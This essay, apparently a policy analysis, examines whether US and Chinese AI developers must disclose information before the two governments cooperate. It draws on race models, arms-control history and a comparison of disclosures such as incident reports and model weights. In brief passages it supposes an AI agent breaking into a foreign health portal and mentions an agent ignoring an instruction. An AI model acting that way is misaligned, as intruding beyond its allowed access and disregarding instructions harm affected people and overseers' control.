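Military systems are largely outside all of these rules. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and China's rules cover services for the public. The American state laws exclude lawful federal activity from their definition of catastrophic risk, and California's also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. A company that sells the same model to civilians and to the Pentagon has to describe the civilian version, but a government learns little from these laws about a rival's military systems.

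Foreign governments outside the EU have almost no right to information from AI developers. Suppose an American company's agent enters an Australian health portal again in 2028, without hurting anyone or deceiving its developer. The company would not have to tell California, New York or Illinois, and no general federal rule would require it to tell Washington. None of these American laws would require anyone to warn Australia. If the portal belonged to a Chinese ministry, Washington could warn Beijing through the incident channel, but only if Washington had found out about the intrusion.

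## Must transparency come before cooperation?

A government can't warn anyone about an intrusion it hasn't heard about, so some observers of the US-China talks want both governments to get more information from their own developers before attempting ambitious cooperation. Critics reply that openness between rivals can speed up a race or expose a country to attack.

### The argument for disclosure first

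The argument has three premises:

1. A government cannot warn of, promise or limit what it cannot see.
2. Neither Washington nor Beijing reliably sees inside its own developers.
3. A rival believes only what it can check.

Lee and Hedlin regard the incident channel as the most concrete result of the September summit, but they argue that neither country's developers now supply the information it would need to carry. They want Washington to publish its current rules for testing frontier models and make them binding, or to pass the FRONTIER Act. In China, they suggest, the internet regulator could define what developers must report while technical bodies develop the tests and check that they work. Chinese testers would also need more computing power. Lee and Hedlin wanted the talks planned for November to deal with what would make the channel work, and they don't ask the two governments to stop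 talking in the meantime.

Existing laws leave large gaps in what the US and Chinese governments can see of private AI developers, so neither government can promise how those developers will behave. Each can still make promises about its own conduct. Biden and Xi could agree to keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons without learning anything new about OpenAI or DeepSeek, because the weapons belong to their governments.

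A state can choose care without being certain that its rival will do the same. In the earlier game with a disaster cost of 400, it needed only 37.5% confidence that its rival would. A government can also learn a good deal about a rival from spies, satellites and published models, without the rival's help.

Still, a promise to stop developing AI would need much better evidence. Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the American firm Gladstone AI, expects a deadly AI accident to push Trump and Xi into negotiating a halt. He told Shapira, in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, that the technology to confirm China's compliance does not exist today. Such an accident is speculative, but leaders who wanted a quick halt would have little time to invent a way of checking it, which is a good reason to develop and test the equipment now.

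Under the first two premises, developers need to disclose information only to their own government. If OpenAI reports an incident to a federal office, Beijing won't learn about it from the report unless someone passes it on. Only the third premise requires disclosure to a rival, and the most serious objections to transparency are about this kind of disclosure.

### When knowing more makes a race worse

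*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.8, it has an 80% chance of success and a 20% chance of causing a disaster.

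A team gets 1 point if it wins and succeeds, and nothing if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams with an enmity of 1, the maximum capability is 2, and the teams' actual capabilities are 1.5 and 1.2.

- If both teams know both numbers, the leader reduces its safety level to 0.3, which is the gap between them. Its score is then 1.2. The follower could match this only by taking no precautions at all, in which case winning would guarantee a disaster. So the leader wins, with a 70% chance of disaster.
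- If each team knows only its own capability, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.75. The chance of disaster is 25%.
- If neither team knows even its own capability, both choose full safety, because cutting precautions would not improve their chances of winning by enough to justify the risk.

Suppose the follower's capability is only 0.5. A leader that can see the gap chooses full safety because it has no need to cut precautions. A leader that knows only its own capability still takes the 25% risk, because its rival might be closer. Knowing a rival's capability therefore raises the risk when the race is close but lowers it when the leader is far ahead.

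The table averages over all the capabilities that two teams might have, using the formulas from *Racing to the Precipice*.

| Enmity and maximum capability | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, maximum 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, maximum 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Enmity 0.5, maximum 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the first two rows, disaster is most likely when each team knows both teams' capabilities. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks when that capability is low, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When both capabilities are public, a strong leader also takes large risks if its rival is close behind, which happens more often than both teams being weak. Armstrong and colleagues noticed the exception in the last row. When enmity is low and cutting precautions matters more relative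 to skill, it can be safer for both teams to know both capabilities than for each to know only its own.

In this model the team with the higher score always wins, but real research involves luck. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds a measure of how "decisive" a race is, meaning how reliably better performance leads to victory. A state whose performance is 0.3 ahead wins about 65% of the time when decisiveness is 2 and about 95% when it is 10.

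In the paper's main numerical example, enmity is 0.9 and the maximum capability is 1.44. Public knowledge of capabilities is safer than each state knowing only its own if decisiveness is below 6, and more dangerous if it is above 6. When decisiveness is low, luck matters a great deal, so a state gains little by cutting precautions even if its rival is close. With public knowledge, a weak state can also see when it is too far behind for cutting precautions to be worthwhile. It is never more dangerous for states to know nothing about capabilities than for each to know its own, but a government can hardly avoid knowing its own.

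Emery-Xu and colleagues use two historical examples to illustrate their theory that reliable information can slow a race or speed it up. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. The United States rushed to build its own, and by 1961 it had 40 such missiles while the Soviet Union had four. Reliable information might have prevented this build-up. The Soviet satellite Sputnik, by contrast, publicly demonstrated a real but narrow lead, and the United States sped up its own programme and launched a satellite four months later. Both examples have other possible explanations, so they are only a weak test of the theory.

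The United States and China are perhaps half a year apart in AI, which is close enough to be worrying if the race is decisive. The race may be decisive if adding chips reliably produces a better model, but less so if progress depends on unpredictable ideas. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid and certain progress can make a race more dangerous by persuading states that cutting precautions will benefit them.

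But each government already knows roughly what the other country's released AI models can do, because developers advertise their test scores and outsiders can use them. Requiring developers to report accidents would reveal little more about those abilities. The theoretical models are a much better reason not to announce the abilities of unreleased systems, because a rival could learn from the announcement that it is closer, or further behind, than it thought.

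States cannot make agreements in either model. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make trust, and therefore agreement, harder to achieve, and Emery-Xu and colleagues leave agreements to future research. The results are evidence against publicising capability, but they provide little evidence about publicising safety practice, because in both models a state chooses its precautions without first seeing its rival's.

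Showing a rival one's precautions can encourage it to be careful too, but only if the precautions are good. If American officials learned that a Chinese developer had skipped an important test, they might become less willing to hold back. Still, a developer that expects others to see its safety practices has a reason to improve them first. Some safety disclosures also reveal capabilities. Publishing a test result that shows a model can break into a bank would alert people to the danger, but it would also show rivals what the model can do.

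### Openness that exposes a state to attack

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states spend so much on weapons when an agreement could preserve the same balance at lower cost. Fear of cheating does not fully explain this, because a state could let inspectors look wherever they wanted. In their model, some agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying.

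Inspectors checking for cheating also learn about the inspected country's weaknesses. Suppose, as an invented example, that inspections deter cheating only if they have at least a 60% chance of detecting it, but that inspections with more than a 50% chance reveal so much that the inspectors' government would rather attack or rearm than keep the agreement. No level of inspection would then work. If better equipment raised the 50% limit to 80%, any chance of detection between 60% and 80% would be acceptable to both sides.

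Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office responsible for his personal security. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Likewise, China's refusal to let foreigners into a laboratory would not be good evidence that the laboratory was breaking an agreement.

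Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because spies could easily see a battleship during the years it took to build. Limits on air forces would have required inspectors, since a factory could switch quickly from civilian to military aircraft. Britain resisted general inspections partly because they might reveal that some of its stocks of war material had fallen "to a dangerously low level".

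The same chips in an AI data centre can serve office workers or an army. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the dilemma this creates for states, which may want to limit military competition but don't want to lose valuable civilian uses. Inspectors need closer access to tell military use from civilian use. That access is less risky at a company that does no military work, but some frontier developers supply the armed forces as well as the public.

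Coe and Vaynman make a strong case against demanding complete openness, but their theory does not imply that governments should keep everything secret. A state can send a rival an incident report without letting anyone into its facilities. Coe and Vaynman also suggest using a neutral inspector who reports only whether a state has complied. That requires both sides to trust the inspector and believe that the other side's spies have not infiltrated the inspection team, which Iraq had good reason to doubt.

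Their evidence also weakens the claim that openness must come first. States could reach some agreements, including SALT I, because they could check compliance without special access. Where they needed access, they negotiated it as part of the agreement. American and Soviet negotiators were still arguing about inspections in the last stages of the talks on intermediate-range missiles, after they had settled other terms. A government that insists on openness before negotiating is asking its rival to concede one of the main things they would negotiate.

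### Copying, reciprocity, misleading reports and delay

American officials who accuse Chinese developers of distillation have an obvious reason to worry about sharing information. But a report that an agent ignored an instruction does not contain the weights, training methods or very large number of answers that a rival would need to copy a model. Developers already publish some warnings of this kind. Thorbecke mentions a recent paper co-authored by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, which warns that the behaviour of AI agents can be "untrustworthy".

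Incident reports can create a different danger if they describe a security weakness before anyone has fixed it. Software companies usually tell the people who can fix the weakness privately and publish the details later. Governments could do the same, provided they immediately warn anyone already under attack.

There is also a risk that only one side will share. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that Washington is so anxious to protect arms-control agreements that it keeps observing them long after its opponents have stopped. Kendra Schaefer, who follows Chinese technology policy at the consultancy Trivium, doubts that China would share what had happened after a serious accident, given its handling of COVID-19 (Trivium China Podcast, *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*).

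This is a strong objection to giving a rival valuable information in the hope of receiving something later, but a much weaker one to sharing a warning that also makes the sender safer. If a flaw affects both American and Chinese agents, the United States benefits when Chinese developers fix it, even if Beijing gives nothing in return. For more sensitive information, the two governments could exchange small pieces, as Jervis advised, and set a date for the exchange to end unless both renewed it. NIPP's criticism is a good reason to prefer automatic expiry, since American officials might be reluctant to end the exchange themselves.

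Developers can also mislead people by reporting selectively. Khrushchev's boast shows how much harm a false claim can do when nobody can check it. A company's claim that its model is safe deserves similar caution, especially if the company chose the tests and published only the good results.

An admission of failure is more believable than an assurance of safety, because few companies would invent an embarrassing accident. A company may still leave out other accidents, but victims can reveal some of them, as Hugging Face did in July. If foreign victims repeatedly discovered incidents that a developer's government had never mentioned, other countries would learn that the government's reports were incomplete. Testers can also repeat a developer's published tests on a released model, which is a better check than asking for more assurances.

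A demand for transparency can also become an excuse for delay. American officials could refuse to cooperate until China opens its laboratories, while Chinese officials refuse to open them until the United States lifts its chip controls. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, writes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that past talks turned into "energetic airings of grievances" or collapsed over unrelated issues.

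Congress could cause a long delay without ill will, because a bill on incident reporting may take years to pass. George Chen, of the advisory firm The Asia Group, expects the US-China talks to become substantive only after the two sides trust each other, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. If they also need substantial disclosure before they can trust each other, substantive talks may never start. A general demand that China become more transparent has no clear point at which it is met, so a government that is serious about a precondition should specify what disclosure it needs, who would receive it, and what the government would do in return.

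Some useful work can begin without new laws. ITIF's *China US Can Compete and Cooperate on AI* (2025) argues that the two countries can conduct joint research, report incidents and test models for weaknesses even if their regulations differ. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, recommends "AI safety in parallel", which he describes as modest and pragmatic but vital. Under this approach, each country can improve its own safety work and share what it is willing to.

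### Four disclosures compared

The following table shows how much reassurance a rival government would get from four disclosures, and what it could gain by misusing them.

| Disclosure | Assurance it gives | Advantage it hands a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Incident report | Shows what failed and how the developer responded, but not what the developer missed or concealed | Small once the weakness is repaired; larger if the report explains how to repeat an attack |
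| Danger-test result | Shows that the developer looked for a particular danger; more convincing if others can repeat the test | A summary gives a rough idea of the model's abilities; the full questions and methods could help someone build a weapon or a better model |
| Training compute | Shows whether a model stayed within an agreed limit, if someone can check the figure; says little about how safe the model is | Helps a rival estimate its position in the race and the cost of catching up |
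| Model weights | Let a rival test the model directly, but don't reveal the developer's other models or its past accidents | Very large, because the rival can run the model, alter it and remove its safeguards |

Incident reports seem the best place to start, because they offer reasonable assurance and governments give up little by sharing them. Results of tests for dangerous capabilities require more care, so a government might tell its rival only whether a model had passed.

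Training compute is the closest to the kind of information that makes the race worse in Armstrong and colleagues' model. A developer's own government needs the figure to enforce a limit, but a foreign government needs it much less until the two countries have agreed on a limit. If the figure were published earlier, the follower might simply learn how much more to spend.

Model weights are a poor choice of evidence to demand as a sign of good faith, because handing them over would give a rival nearly everything it wanted and still leave it uncertain about any secret models. Many Chinese developers publish their weights anyway, for their own reasons, and Trivium China Podcast reports that roughly 70% of the derivative models on Hugging Face are built on Chinese base models. Publishing the weights makes the Chinese models easier for foreigners to test, but it hasn't removed American suspicion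 of their developers.

### Which steps need disclosure first

Governments can talk to each other without requiring developers to disclose anything new. Washington and Beijing agreed on an incident channel before either had a complete system for collecting reports. They can use it now to ask about an attack or warn of something they already know. Reliable warnings about accidents inside private companies will depend on better reporting rules, but the two governments need not wait for those rules to test the channel. Washington and Moscow also set up their 1963 hotline before any agreement on what to report.

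The Straits Times reports that the lack of private-sector involvement raises doubts about whether the alert system will be used effectively. Thorbecke recommends direct channels for companies and researchers in the two countries to share safety information. These might be quicker than going through ministries, though companies would need clear permission from their governments and rules about what not to share.

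Parallel declarations have also gone ahead without new disclosure, as the statement on nuclear weapons did in 2024. But a declaration about the behaviour of private frontier models would depend on disclosure by their developers. A president who promises that no American developer will release a model capable of helping terrorists make a pathogen needs to know what the developers' tests have found. Without those results, even a sincere president has little basis for expecting the promise to be kept.

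Shared standards and disclosure can develop together, because testers can't compare their methods without disclosing something to each other. They could begin with harmless tests on open models and exchange more once they know the other side's results are reliable. The Center for American Progress suggests that the two governments establish a way to define urgent safety concerns and share research. The governments could agree on what counts as an urgent concern before either disclosed any confidential test results.

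Binding limits differ in how much transparency they require. States accepted limits on battleships and a ban on blinding lasers without first opening their military facilities. A limit on the number of very large AI data centres might work similarly, because satellites could find most of them. A limit on what a model can do would require much more transparency. Each government would first need access to its own developers' test results to enforce the limit at home, but it would not have to share them with its rival before negotiations began.

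The leader might also have to offer the follower something in exchange for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models an agreement in which the follower gives up one technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries with it. When the rewards for being ahead are high, the agreement works only for some sizes of the gap between the two countries. The leader's disclosures are part of what it offers in such a deal, so it would be foolish to make them all beforehand.

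Verifying binding limits requires disclosure to the other side, but the treaty itself can set out what inspectors may see and when. Before signing it, the two governments need confidence that the inspection equipment works and doesn't leak secrets. They could gain some of that confidence by testing power sensors and the guarded room on an open model while engineers from both countries try to cheat.
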